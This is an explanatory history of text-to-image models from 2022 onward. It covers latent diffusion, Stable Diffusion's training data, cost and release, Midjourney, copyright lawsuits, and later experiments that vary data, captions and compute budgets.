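Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. It failed to draw a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Alexander thought that "a slightly better language model would solve most" of these problems. *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* quotes a commenter called Vitor, who disagreed and wrote that truly solving them "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

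In June 2022 they bet $100 on whether an image model could do it by June 2025, as Alexander (2025) recalled in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The model had ten tries at each of five prompts and had to get at least three prompts right.

Alexander prematurely claimed victory in September 2022. That December, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked forecasters whether a model would satisfy an outside judge, Edwin Chen, in 2023. They put the chance at 90 per cent, but no model satisfied him that year. About two and a half years after the bet began, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* judged that a later Google model got four of the five prompts right but still failed on the raven.

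On 8 July 2025 Alexander again declared that he had won. The next day Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had good grounds for claiming the bet, but denied that this meant AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander acknowledged that models still struggled with very complex prompts. Image models improved a great deal on the kind of prompt that DALL-E 2 had failed on, although it took about three years, not the few months Alexander had first expected. Testing five prompts known in advance can't show whether a model can combine any set of objects and relations.

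## Latent diffusion, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney

OpenAI and Google kept DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti on their own computers. Midjourney, a smaller company, opened its image generator to everyone on 12 July 2022 as a commercial service and published hardly any technical details. Stability AI, also a smaller company, released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, and anyone could download the whole model and run it on a good gaming PC. Latent diffusion, a method from a German university group, made this possible by carrying out the diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture.

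### Compressing before diffusing

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) sought to reduce the computation that diffusion models need. Most of the information in a digital image describes detail too fine for people to notice. The simplified loss of Ho and colleagues gives such detail little weight, but the network must still process every pixel at every step, during both training and image generation.

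Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion models needed a lot of computing power. According to Rombach and colleagues, training them took 150 to 1,000 V100-days. Generating 50,000 images, the number researchers commonly use to calculate FID on ImageNet, took about five days on an A100, or nearly 9 seconds per image.

Latent diffusion divides the work between two networks. An autoencoder first learns to compress images by removing detail that people can't see, and to fill in plausible detail when it reconstructs them. The diffusion model then trains only on the compressed images, called latents. To generate an image, the program starts with random noise in the shape of a latent, removes the noise step by step, and runs the autoencoder's decoder once at the end to turn the latent into a full image.

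Stable Diffusion's pictures are 512 pixels wide. Its autoencoder shrinks both sides by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers for each cell of the resulting grid:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers in the image

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers in the latent

The latent is 48 times smaller than the image. Its grid is the same size as the small pictures that GLIDE and Imagen generate first, but those systems need additional diffusion models to enlarge those pictures.

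Computation falls by less than a factor of 48, probably in part because the autoencoder still has to process the full-size image. In a test on filling holes in photographs, Rombach and colleagues compared a pixel model with a latent model that handled one-sixteenth as many numbers. The latent model trained about three times as fast and generated 512-by-512-pixel images about five times as fast.

### Training the autoencoder

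An autoencoder that only minimises the error of each pixel produces blurry copies. Rombach and colleagues therefore also compared the original and the copy using an image-recognition network, which responds more to shapes and textures than to exact colour values. They also added a discriminator, like the one in a GAN, trained to distinguish small patches of the copy from patches of real images. Training the autoencoder this way required no captions.

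A last term in the loss keeps the latents from growing very large. In one version it pulls them towards a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a weight of only about one millionth. That is too weak to fix the scale, so the researchers also divide the latents by their standard deviation before adding noise. Suppose this standard deviation is 5. At the point where the image is multiplied by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6, the image would have a spread of 4 and the noise only 0.6, so the noise would hide very little. After the division, the spreads are 0.8 and 0.6.

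DALL-E had also compressed its images, and GLIDE's developers had shown that they lost much of their realism as a result. The new autoencoder avoided most of this loss. Rombach and colleagues tested a version with the same grid as DALL-E's, 32 by 32 cells for a 256-pixel image, and a list of 16,384 tokens instead of 8,192. They compressed and rebuilt ImageNet photographs, and the FID between the copies and the originals was 32.01 for DALL-E's autoencoder and 1.14 for the new one.

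However, the new autoencoder's copies were hardly more accurate pixel by pixel than DALL-E's. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures this kind of accuracy, was 23.1, compared with 22.8 for DALL-E's. The improvement came mainly from replacing lost texture with convincing texture, which is good enough for an invented picture. Rombach and colleagues warned that their method was less suitable for tasks that need exact detail.

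### How much compression is best

The researchers then trained diffusion models on ImageNet with six compression factors, where a factor of 8 means each side of the image shrinks to an eighth of its length. All models had a similar number of parameters and trained for 2 million steps on a single A100. The last column of the table shows the number of steps multiplied by the number of images in each step.

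| Factor | Grid for a 256-pixel image | FID of rebuilt photographs | Images processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pixels) | 256 × 256 | – | 14 million |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.16 | 18 million |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 0.58 | 80 million |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 1.14 | 128 million |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 5.15 | 224 million |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 31.83 | 224 million |

Models with downsampling factors of 1 and 2 improved slowly during training. The model with a factor of 32 stopped improving early because the encoder had discarded information that the decoder could not restore. Factors of 4 and 8 gave the best balance of speed and quality, and after 2 million steps the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the pixel model.

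That gap exaggerates how much better latents are to learn from, since the pixel model had trained on only about a ninth as many images. But the advantage of compression is that a model can train on more images with the same processor. Rombach and colleagues also compared the models after 35 V100-days each and found much the same pattern.

With more training, a latent model with a downsampling factor of 4 reached an FID of 10.56 on ImageNet without guidance. This took 271 V100-days, plus 29 for the autoencoder, or about a third of the 916 V100-days used by Dhariwal and Nichol's pixel model, which scored 10.94. Dhariwal and Nichol's two-stage system, which generated small images and then enlarged them, took only about 350 V100-days, and with guidance its FID was only slightly worse than the 3.60 of guided latent diffusion. Generating small images first therefore achieved much of the same saving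 in compute.

### Cross-attention and the caption

The U-Net that removes the noise receives the caption through cross-attention. Each position in the image draws information from the tokens of the caption, whereas in ordinary attention the tokens of a sentence draw information from one another.

The network computes a list of numbers called a query, q, for each image position, and two lists for each token, a key k and a value v. The weight of token j is

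weight of j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / sum over all tokens i of exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q · k means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of the lists. The position then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its token's weight. Suppose d is 4 and, at a position on the side of a bus, q · k is 4 for "red", 2 for "bus" and 0 for "a". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The word "red" influences this position most, while a position in the sky might have similar weights for all three words.

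GLIDE's U-Net also attended to individual caption tokens, and AttnGAN had weighted individual words for each image region in 2017. Rombach and colleagues generalized the mechanism to accept any input that a network can turn into a list of embeddings. They also trained models to generate scenes from labelled boxes that show where each object should go.

"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" first presented a text-to-image model with 645 million parameters. It was trained on LAION's data and then on Conceptual Captions, where it reached an FID of 17.01, compared with 22.61 for an autoregressive model more than four times its size. A revision of the paper replaced it with a 1.45-billion-parameter model trained on LAION-400M. With classifier-free guidance, this model scored an FID of 12.63 on MS-COCO, close to GLIDE's 12.24.

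The latent model trained for 390,000 steps of 680 pairs, or 265 million examples, which is about a nineteenth as many as GLIDE and less than one full pass through LAION-400M. Its similar FID was much stronger evidence for the quality of LAION's data than the volunteers' own small tests, though it doesn't prove that people would have liked its pictures as much as GLIDE's.

### The people behind Stable Diffusion

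Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, two of the paper's five authors, led the work on Stable Diffusion. Rombach belonged to Björn Ommer's research group, which had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich and published its software under the name CompVis. Esser had joined Runway, a company that makes video-editing software. The start-up Stability AI provided the computers. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI also thanked LAION and the volunteer group EleutherAI, and mentioned ideas from Katherine Crowson, by then its lead developer for generative AI.

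Each partner described the project from its own perspective. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credited Ommer's group with the underlying algorithm, while Time Machine's *Revolutionizing AI* described Stability AI as a supporter whose servers were used to train the model. The public mostly associated the program with Stability AI, but the method came from a university and was published before the company's training run. Runway released the next version, 1.5, in October 2022.

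### Training data and the aesthetic filter

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the training stages. Each step used 2,048 image-caption pairs, so the number of examples is the number of steps multiplied by 2,048. The table covers the stages that led to version 1.4, which Stability AI recommended at the public release.

| Data | Image width (pixels) | Steps | Examples, with repeats |
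|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 256 | 237,000 | 485 million |
| LAION-High-Resolution | 512 | 194,000 | 397 million |
| LAION "improved aesthetics" | 512 | 515,000 | 1,055 million |
| LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+ | 512 | 225,000 | 461 million |

The total is about 2.4 billion examples, less than half as many as GLIDE or Imagen processed. The model trained on at most 21 per cent of the 2.32 billion pairs in LAION-2B-en in the first stage, and on selected subsets after that. It may therefore never have trained on much of the English collection, which served as a pool for choosing those subsets.

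Almost two-thirds of the examples came from the two aesthetic subsets. Early testers of Stable Diffusion supplied ratings for the CLIP-based formula that scores how attractive an image is. For the third stage, the developers kept images with a predicted score above 5, an original size of at least 512 by 512 pixels and an estimated watermark probability below 50 per cent. The last subset contained about 600 million images, five times as many as the first release of LAION-Aesthetics.

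The filter made the program's typical output more attractive, but it also let a fairly small group of testers influence what millions of users would see. In August 2022, Andy Baio and Simon Willison examined 12 million images from the aesthetic data and found that about 47 per cent came from 100 websites. The larger sources included blogs, shops and sites where artists show their work, such as DeviantArt.

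Stable Diffusion's developers used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and kept its parameters fixed, whereas the 2021 paper had trained a new encoder. They credited the idea of using a fixed, pretrained encoder to Imagen. CLIP's text encoder has 123 million parameters, compared with 4.6 billion for Imagen's, and Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 860 million. Stable Diffusion therefore depended on OpenAI's undisclosed image-caption pairs to interpret prompts, as it already did for the selection of its training data.

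CompVis reported that Stable Diffusion could not write legible text, often drew faces badly, and struggled with prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". DALL-E 2's developers had blamed similar mistakes on that model's single CLIP embedding. Stable Diffusion receives a separate embedding for each token and still makes them, so the single embedding can't be the whole explanation. Imagen's results suggest that a larger text encoder would have helped.

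### The cost of training

The developers used 256 A100s for 150,000 processor-hours, or about 24 days. This agrees with Stability AI's statement that training took about a month on its cluster of 4,000 A100s. The usual cost figure is $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour, which covers only processor time, not salaries or what OpenAI had spent on CLIP.

An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the processors ran at a third of this speed, the same guess as for DALL-E, the training compute was

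150,000 × 3,600 × 312 trillion / 3 ≈ 5.6 × 10²² FLOP

DALL-E had used about 4 × 10²² floating-point operations in training, and Parti about 45 × 10²². Stable Diffusion was therefore not a small training run by the standards of 2021. Latent diffusion made it possible to train on 512-pixel images with roughly the compute that DALL-E had used for images half as wide. The cost was far beyond most university groups, but a start-up could raise the money.

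### Release to the public

Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand of them had received the code the week before, and that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported that the code and trained parameters became public on 22 August. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use but prohibits uses such as harassment and the exploitation of children. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software included a classifier that removed unwanted images by default. Users could adjust the classifier and, because they had the code, could also remove it.

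Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, while DALL-E's parameters alone would have taken up 24 gigabytes. Stable Diffusion could produce a picture in a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. People without one could use Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, which opened for public testing on the day the model was released, according to PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022).

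Willison (2022) argued in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Programmers could now change the model itself, which they could not do with a service that only returned finished pictures. Within months they had trained it further on Japanese-style cartoons, reduced its memory needs to 2.4 gigabytes and built their own interfaces. Researchers found ways to teach it a new object or person from a handful of photographs.

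### Midjourney

David Holz, who had co-founded the motion-sensor company Leap Motion, started Midjourney in San Francisco. People used it through the chat service Discord, typing a command and a description to get four pictures, which they could then enlarge or vary.

Midjourney released its first version in February 2022, its second in April and its third in July, two weeks after the open beta began. Version 4 followed in November, and by July 2026 the company had reached version 8.2. Holz told the technology site The Register in August 2022 that Midjourney was already profitable.

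Midjourney's pictures soon reached a wide audience. *The Economist* used one on a cover in June 2022. Later that summer, Jason Allen won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with a Midjourney image printed on canvas. The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway.

In an interview with Forbes that September, Holz called the training data a big scrape of the internet and said that the company used openly published datasets. He had not asked living artists or other copyright holders for permission, and he argued that there was no real way to collect a hundred million images and know where they all came from. This argument is only partly convincing, because LAION's lists give the web address of every image, which often leads to the photographer or artist. Finding the legal owner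 of each image would still have been a huge task.

Midjourney has not published the names of its training datasets, the number of images in them, the design and size of its models or the compute used to train them. It used Google's TPU chips from version 4 onwards and spent nine months training version 6 from scratch. Without the missing details, outsiders can't tell how much of Midjourney's rapid improvement came from data, methods or money.

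### Early user numbers

Before its public release, Stable Diffusion had more than 10,000 testers, who made 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. When OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in late September 2022, it reported more than 1.5 million users and over 2 million images a day, or between one and two per user. Price probably explains the difference, since OpenAI gave users a small monthly allowance and charged for more, while Stability AI's testers were enthusiasts who could experiment freely.

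Midjourney's Discord server had roughly a million members by August. In October, Stability AI announced that DreamStudio had passed a million registered users, who had made 170 million images. These figures all come from the companies and measure different things, and a registered user may have tried a service only once. The figures also leave out people who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers. Even so, millions of people were clearly using text-to-image programs within three months of Midjourney's open beta.

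### Lawsuits against the model makers

Artists and companies have also sued the firms that trained image generators. Unlike the Hamburg case against LAION, these suits are about whether training on a copyrighted picture requires permission and whether the finished model or its output contains an illegal copy.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English High Court in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its pictures. Stability AI replied that all of the training had taken place on Amazon's servers in the United States. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training and argued mainly that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom by offering it for download.

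The court largely rejected Getty's case on 4 November 2025. It held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its parameters do not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point, because some early versions could produce pictures with imitations of its watermark. The court did not decide whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. Getty has also sued Stability AI in the United States.

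The model's size supports the court's view of the parameters. The U-Net and text encoder have 983 million parameters, which take up about 3.9 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Even if the model had been trained on only the 485 million examples of its first stage, that would be about 8 bytes per image, whereas a small web image takes up tens of thousands of bytes. Stability AI's description of the release as a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity" was therefore misleading, and it did not help the company's legal position.

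An average is a poor guide to individual pictures, though. CompVis warned that the training data still contained duplicates and that the model had memorised some of the repeated images. To look for such cases, in early 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each. They found only about a hundred near-copies, but the owner of one of the copied images would have a stronger argument than Getty had.

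In the United States, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on 13 January 2023. They claimed that the companies had infringed the rights of millions of artists by training on images from the web without consent. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their first complaint but let them amend it. The amended complaint added more artists as plaintiffs and Runway as a defendant. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed.

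The companies' main defence in America is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use serves a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The companies say that a model learns general patterns from pictures to make new ones. Artists reply that the new pictures compete with theirs, and that the models can imitate a particular artist's style on request.

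Film studios can present evidence more easily, because anyone can recognise their characters. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, calling it "a bottomless pit of plagiarism". Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September over characters including Superman and Scooby-Doo. If the program draws Superman when asked, a studio doesn't have to show what was in the training data, so keeping that data secret helps Midjourney less than it would in a case about training alone.

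The court combined the studios' cases in November 2025. Midjourney relies on fair use. In July 2026 it asked for further review of a ruling on how much the studios must reveal about their own use of AI to make images and videos for the public. It argued that a studio has a weaker case against fair use if it uses AI systems trained on copyrighted work. The same month, the car photography company EVOX Productions sued Midjourney over tens of thousands of vehicle pictures and alleged that Midjourney had also removed watermarks and copyright information. The American suits were still open in late 2026.

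## Experiments since 2022 that vary the data, the method and the budget

DALL-E 2, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion differ in data, method and budget all at once, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed. GLIDE's comparison with DALL-E was an exception, because it used the same data and similar compute. Since 2023 other groups have changed one factor and tried to hold the others nearly constant. Few of their experiments fully isolate that factor, because most reuse networks already trained on web captions.

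### GANs trained on web data

If a large web dataset were enough, a GAN trained on one should also generate good images. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this with GigaGAN in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They based it on StyleGAN2, the generator behind LAFITE, and trained it on LAION-2B-en and COYO-700M, another public collection of web image-caption pairs.

Making StyleGAN2 almost six times larger worsened its FID, so the researchers changed the design step by step. They trained every version in the table except the last for 100,000 steps of 256 images each. The FIDs are for 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they aren't comparable with the usual scores for 30,000 larger images.

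| Version | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with a text input | 28 million | 29.91 |
| StyleGAN2, enlarged | 159 million | 34.07 |
| StyleGAN2, retuned | 26 million | 28.11 |
| with attention | 59 million | 23.87 |
| with mismatched captions in the loss | 59 million | 21.66 |
| with filters that depend on the caption | 80 million | 19.97 |
| with more layers | 162 million | 19.18 |
| with a loss computed by CLIP | 162 million | 14.88 |
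| with training at several image sizes and a second discriminator based on CLIP | 164 million | 13.67 |
| larger network, longer training | 653 million | 9.18 |

Some of these changes were old ideas. In 2016, Reed and colleagues trained a discriminator to reject real photographs paired with the wrong captions, and GigaGAN does this with both real and generated images. A network's filters are small pattern detectors that it slides across an image. StyleGAN2 has one set of filters per layer, while GigaGAN has several and blends them in proportions that depend on the caption.

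The enlarged StyleGAN2 has an FID of 34.07 and the version with more layers has an FID of 19.18, though both have about 160 million parameters and were trained for the same number of steps. The 15-point difference therefore came from the design, although attention makes each step take more compute.

The finished GigaGAN has a billion parameters, including those of a second network that enlarges the images. Its FID on MS-COCO was 9.09, against 9.62 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a difference too small to mean much. It took 4,783 A100-days to train, about three-quarters of Stable Diffusion's 6,250, and generates a picture in 0.13 seconds instead of 2.9. Kang and colleagues still considered its pictures less realistic than DALL-E 2's and a worse match to the prompt, and they suspected that FID was misleading in this case.

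In *StyleGAN-T*, Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN with a fixed compute budget of four weeks on 64 A100s, about a quarter of Stable Diffusion's. They used 250 million image-caption pairs, as many as OpenAI had collected for DALL-E. At 64 by 64 pixels the GAN had an FID of 7.30, slightly better than GLIDE's 7.40. At 256 by 256 pixels its FID was 13.90, worse than the 8.59 they list for Stable Diffusion, a figure that is a point better than the one in the GigaGAN paper. Only about a ninth of the training time went to images larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Sauer and colleagues attributed the weaker result at the higher resolution to the part of the network that enlarges the images, but left open whether more capacity or longer training would fix it.

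They also tested their design changes on Conceptual 12M with a small budget. A new generator lowered the FID from 51.88 to 45.10, a new discriminator lowered it to 26.77, and a loss computed by CLIP lowered it to 20.52. The largest gain came from the discriminator, which needed no additional text because it was built on DINO, a network that learns from images without captions.

GANs, like diffusion and autoregressive models, could therefore make use of hundreds of millions of web pairs. But the GANs of 2020 needed more than extra data. StyleGAN2 got worse when Kang and colleagues enlarged it, and both groups needed attention or other newer components, as well as CLIP, to get good results. LAFITE had an FID of 26.94 with 3.3 million pairs and 75 million trained parameters. StyleGAN-T roughly halved that FID with 76 times as many pairs, but its generator also had about 14 times as many parameters,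 so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

### The number of pairs

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained the Stable Diffusion 2 network on different amounts of data. This model succeeded the 2022 release and has a U-Net of about the same size. By the time they downloaded LAION's English pairs, many links no longer worked, which left them with 1.1 billion images. They trained one model on all of these and others on random subsets of 90 million, 10 million and 1 million.

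On MS-COCO captions, the models trained on 10 million and 90 million pairs did about as well as the one trained on 1.1 billion. FID worsened only at 1 million pairs. Gokaslan and colleagues suggested that the network might be too small to benefit from more pairs.

This is the most direct test of quantity here, and its result is surprising, but MS-COCO mostly tests common subjects. Its captions describe kitchens, streets and dogs, which are common in any random sample of the web. If a fruit appears in 1,000 of the 1.1 billion pairs, a random subset of 10 million contains about nine pictures of it, and a subset of 1 million contains about one. A model could be unable to draw that fruit without any effect on its FID. Groups that wanted programs to draw almost anything therefore had more reason to collect pictures of rare things than this test can show.

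Later work also suggests that choosing pairs well can make up for having fewer of them. Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) summarise several such studies in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?* A selection method called Alchemist (2025) matched the results of a full dataset using only half of the data. MONET (2026) is an openly licensed collection of 105 million pairs, filtered from 2.9 billion and given new captions.

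A scaling study by Chickering and others (2026), also summarised there, points partly in the other direction. To make the best use of a given amount of compute, image generators needed roughly ten times as much data per parameter as language models. They also trained well on repeated passes through the same images, so reusing a small collection can partly replace a larger one. If these findings hold generally, the value of extra pairs depends on the size of the network. A billion pairs may be more than a U-Net with 865 million parameters can use, but still help a much larger model.

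### Captions written by a model

Image captioning improved along with image generation, and from 2022 some developers replaced their web captions with synthetic ones. Parti's training data included synthetic captions for images that came only with labels. In 2023, OpenAI tested synthetic captions more systematically for DALL-E 3.

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues wanted to replace captions such as "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", the alt text for a picture of a bathtub. Even accurate captions usually mention only the main subject and leave out the background, the number of objects, their positions and any visible text.

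Their captioner is a language model that receives CLIP's embedding of an image and predicts a description token by token. After training on ordinary image-caption pairs, it also tended to omit details, so they trained two versions a little longer on small sets of captions. The version trained on short descriptions of the main subject described one picture as a white modern bathtub on a wooden floor. The version trained on long descriptions also mentioned the lamps, the window and a potted plant.

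They then trained three identical diffusion models on the same images for 500,000 steps of 2,048 images, or about a billion examples each. They trained one on the original captions, one on 95 per cent short synthetic captions and one on 95 per cent long ones. They generated 50,000 pictures with each model and used the public version of CLIP to score how well the pictures matched their captions. The score is the average cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

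With original captions as prompts, both models trained on synthetic captions had slightly higher CLIP scores than the third. With long synthetic captions as prompts, their lead was clear, although all the scores on that chart, including those from early in training, fall within about two and a half points. Small differences in CLIP score can accompany large differences in how often models draw prompts correctly. On MS-COCO captions, DALL-E 3 scored 32.0 and DALL-E 2 scored 31.4, but on DrawBench DALL-E 3 drew 70.4 per cent of the prompts correctly and DALL-E 2 drew 49.0 per cent, according to a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images.

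The experiment kept the images, the network and the training steps fixed, so the captions must have caused the improvement. Its weakness is the scoring, because the long test captions came from the same captioner as the training captions, which favoured the models that had learned its style. CLIP also reads at most 76 tokens, so its scores don't reflect the later details of a long description. The smaller gain on original captions is therefore more reliable.

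Betker and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic captions, trying 65, 80, 90 and 95 per cent. They kept some original captions because a model trained only on synthetic ones may pick up the captioner's habits, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop. The 65 per cent mixture was so far behind that they stopped testing it, and the 95 per cent mixture was the best.

A model trained this way works best with long prompts, which people seldom write, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand short requests into detailed descriptions. Lengthening the DrawBench prompts raised DALL-E 3's score by 10.6 points to 81.0 per cent, but DALL-E 2's by only 3.4 points. Betker and colleagues warned against attributing DALL-E 3's whole lead to its captions, because the model had many other improvements that they could not test separately.

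Synthetic captions don't help with every kind of prompt. Gokaslan and colleagues recaptioned 90 million LAION images with BLIP-2, a public captioning model, and trained the Stable Diffusion 2 network on the new pairs. Compared with training on the original text, the results were almost the same on MS-COCO captions but much worse on web captions from Conceptual Captions. MS-COCO's captions, like BLIP-2's, are plain sentences about what is visible, whereas web text is full of names and search terms.

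Mixing original and synthetic captions also works well for recognition. *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning* tested synthetic captions on a pool of 128 million pairs from DataComp, the contest in filtering web data. The mixture beat the contest's best filter by 2 per cent on ImageNet and by 4 per cent on average over 38 tasks. It was also twice as good at finding the right Flickr or MS-COCO photo for a caption.

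### Openly licensed photographs

Gokaslan and colleagues used BLIP-2 mainly to avoid LAION's copyright problems. They returned to YFCC100M, the Flickr collection from 2014, downloaded its photos again at full resolution and dropped those whose licences prohibit altered versions. That left about 67 million images, 26 million of which also allow commercial use. Only 31 per cent had any text, often just a title or a web address. BLIP-2 wrote new captions for the photos in about 1,120 A100-hours, less than 1 per cent of the processor time that Stability AI reported for training Stable Diffusion 2.

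They trained three models, called CommonCanvas, and asked people to compare each with the public Stable Diffusion 2 on PartiPrompts:

| Model | Images | U-Net parameters | Share preferring it to Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial licences | 26 million | 865 million | 37% |
| Small, all licences | 67 million | 865 million | 38% |
| Large, all licences | 67 million | 2.6 billion | no significant difference |

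The small models have the same U-Net as Stable Diffusion 2 but performed clearly worse. Stable Diffusion 2 may have done better because of more images, different images, its original captions or longer training, and this comparison can't separate those explanations. The number of images is the least likely one, because going from 26 to 67 million made almost no difference. The large model matched Stable Diffusion 2 with 3 per cent of the data, but only with a network three times the size.

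The Flickr photos also had gaps. CommonCanvas did worse on faces and paintings and was less able to draw particular celebrities, partly because of the captions. BLIP-2 captioned a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". A generator trained on this caption may draw such a dog, but it has no way to connect it with the name. That may be an advantage for a company worried about lawsuits, but it makes it harder to measure the value of web captions, since alt text often supplies the names of people, places, products and artists.

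### ImageNet alone

Degeorge and colleagues used a far smaller collection, the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. ImageNet has labels but no captions, so they first trained networks on the phrase "An image of" followed by the label. They then trained the same networks on detailed descriptions written by LLaVA, another public captioning model. Their figures here come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

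GenEval measured how well the networks followed short prompts that specify particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. A score of 1 would mean that every image matched its prompt.

| Network | Text | FID, ImageNet | FID, MS-COCO | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-I | labels | 20.14 | 71.00 | 0.11 |
| DiT-I | LLaVA captions | 6.29 | 45.71 | 0.55 |
| TextRIN-I | labels | 84.77 | 46.35 | 0.17 |
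| TextRIN-I | LLaVA captions | 6.16 | 49.89 | 0.55 |

These effects of the text are unusually large, and they are well isolated because the images did not change. A label such as "golden retriever" leaves out the grass, the ball and the child beside the dog. ImageNet has no general label for a person, although people appear in many of its photos. A network trained only on labels can't learn the words for things the labels leave out, however often it processes the pictures.

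With so few images, the networks that worked on compressed images also began to overfit after about 200,000 steps, so further training made them worse at new prompts. A network that worked directly on pixels did not overfit. Degeorge and colleagues thought the compressed images were easier to memorise because the autoencoder removes so much fine detail.

To remedy this, they pasted a reduced copy of one photo onto another and had LLaVA describe the result. The network trained on these composites only when the added noise was strong enough to hide the edges. This raised one network's GenEval score from 0.51 to 0.61. Enlarging that network afterwards brought no further gain, which suggests that the images had become the limiting factor. The final model has a billion parameters and also uses MIRO, a method that gives the network scores for how much people would like each training image.

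| Model | Training images | GenEval | DPG-Bench | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | billions | 0.43 | 63.2 | 21.3 |
| PixArt-α | 25 million | 0.48 | 71.1 | 22.6 |
| SDXL | billions | 0.55 | 74.7 | 22.0 |
| FLUX-dev | not given | 0.67 | 84.0 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet-only model | 1.2 million | 0.67 | 81.2 | 20.8 |

SDXL is Stability AI's larger model from 2023, and FLUX-dev is a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, where Rombach and Esser later worked. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer and more complicated prompts than GenEval, the ImageNet-only model beat SDXL by 6.5 points according to the paper's table, though the abstract gives 12. PickScore estimates which pictures people would prefer, and the ImageNet-only model scored lowest on it, below even Stable Diffusion 1.5.

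The ImageNet models also did poorly on FID. Those trained on LLaVA captions scored between 44 and 50 on MS-COCO, worse than DALL-E's 27.5 and even AttnGAN's 35.49, although AttnGAN had trained on MS-COCO itself. These figures are for the intermediate models, and the final one may do better. ImageNet's photos mostly show a single object close up, so pictures that resemble them will differ from MS-COCO's crowded scenes.

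GenEval is also biased, because it tests common objects and simple relations. Degeorge and colleagues also used a prompt extender, which expands short prompts into longer ones like those in the training data. Some of the lead may come from the extender, though an older model such as SDXL might have gained less from it, as DALL-E 2 did. The experiment shows that a network can learn from 1.2 million well-described images how to put objects together as requested, but not that it can learn from them what everything looks like. When Degeorge and colleagues asked for things that ImageNet lacks, the network approximated them from similar things it had learned.

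### Smaller budgets

The ImageNet experiment was cheap, at about 500 hours on H100 processors, the successors to the A100. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, the training compute was

500 × 3,600 × 990 trillion / 3 ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about a hundredth of the estimate for Stable Diffusion. The figure leaves out LLaVA's work on the captions and the training of the borrowed networks, including Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder.

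Some savings come from better engineering, without any change to the method or the data. Gokaslan and colleagues made training 2.71 times as fast for their version of Stable Diffusion 2. They computed the latents and caption embeddings once, before training, instead of on every pass. They also used faster attention code, stored more numbers at 16 bits and divided the network among the processors more efficiently. Many of these techniques could have sped up training in 2022.

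Other savings come from the method, such as compressing images before diffusion. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that compression is still worthwhile, because large models learn substantially more slowly from pixels than from latents. This agrees with what Rombach and colleagues found on ImageNet in 2021.

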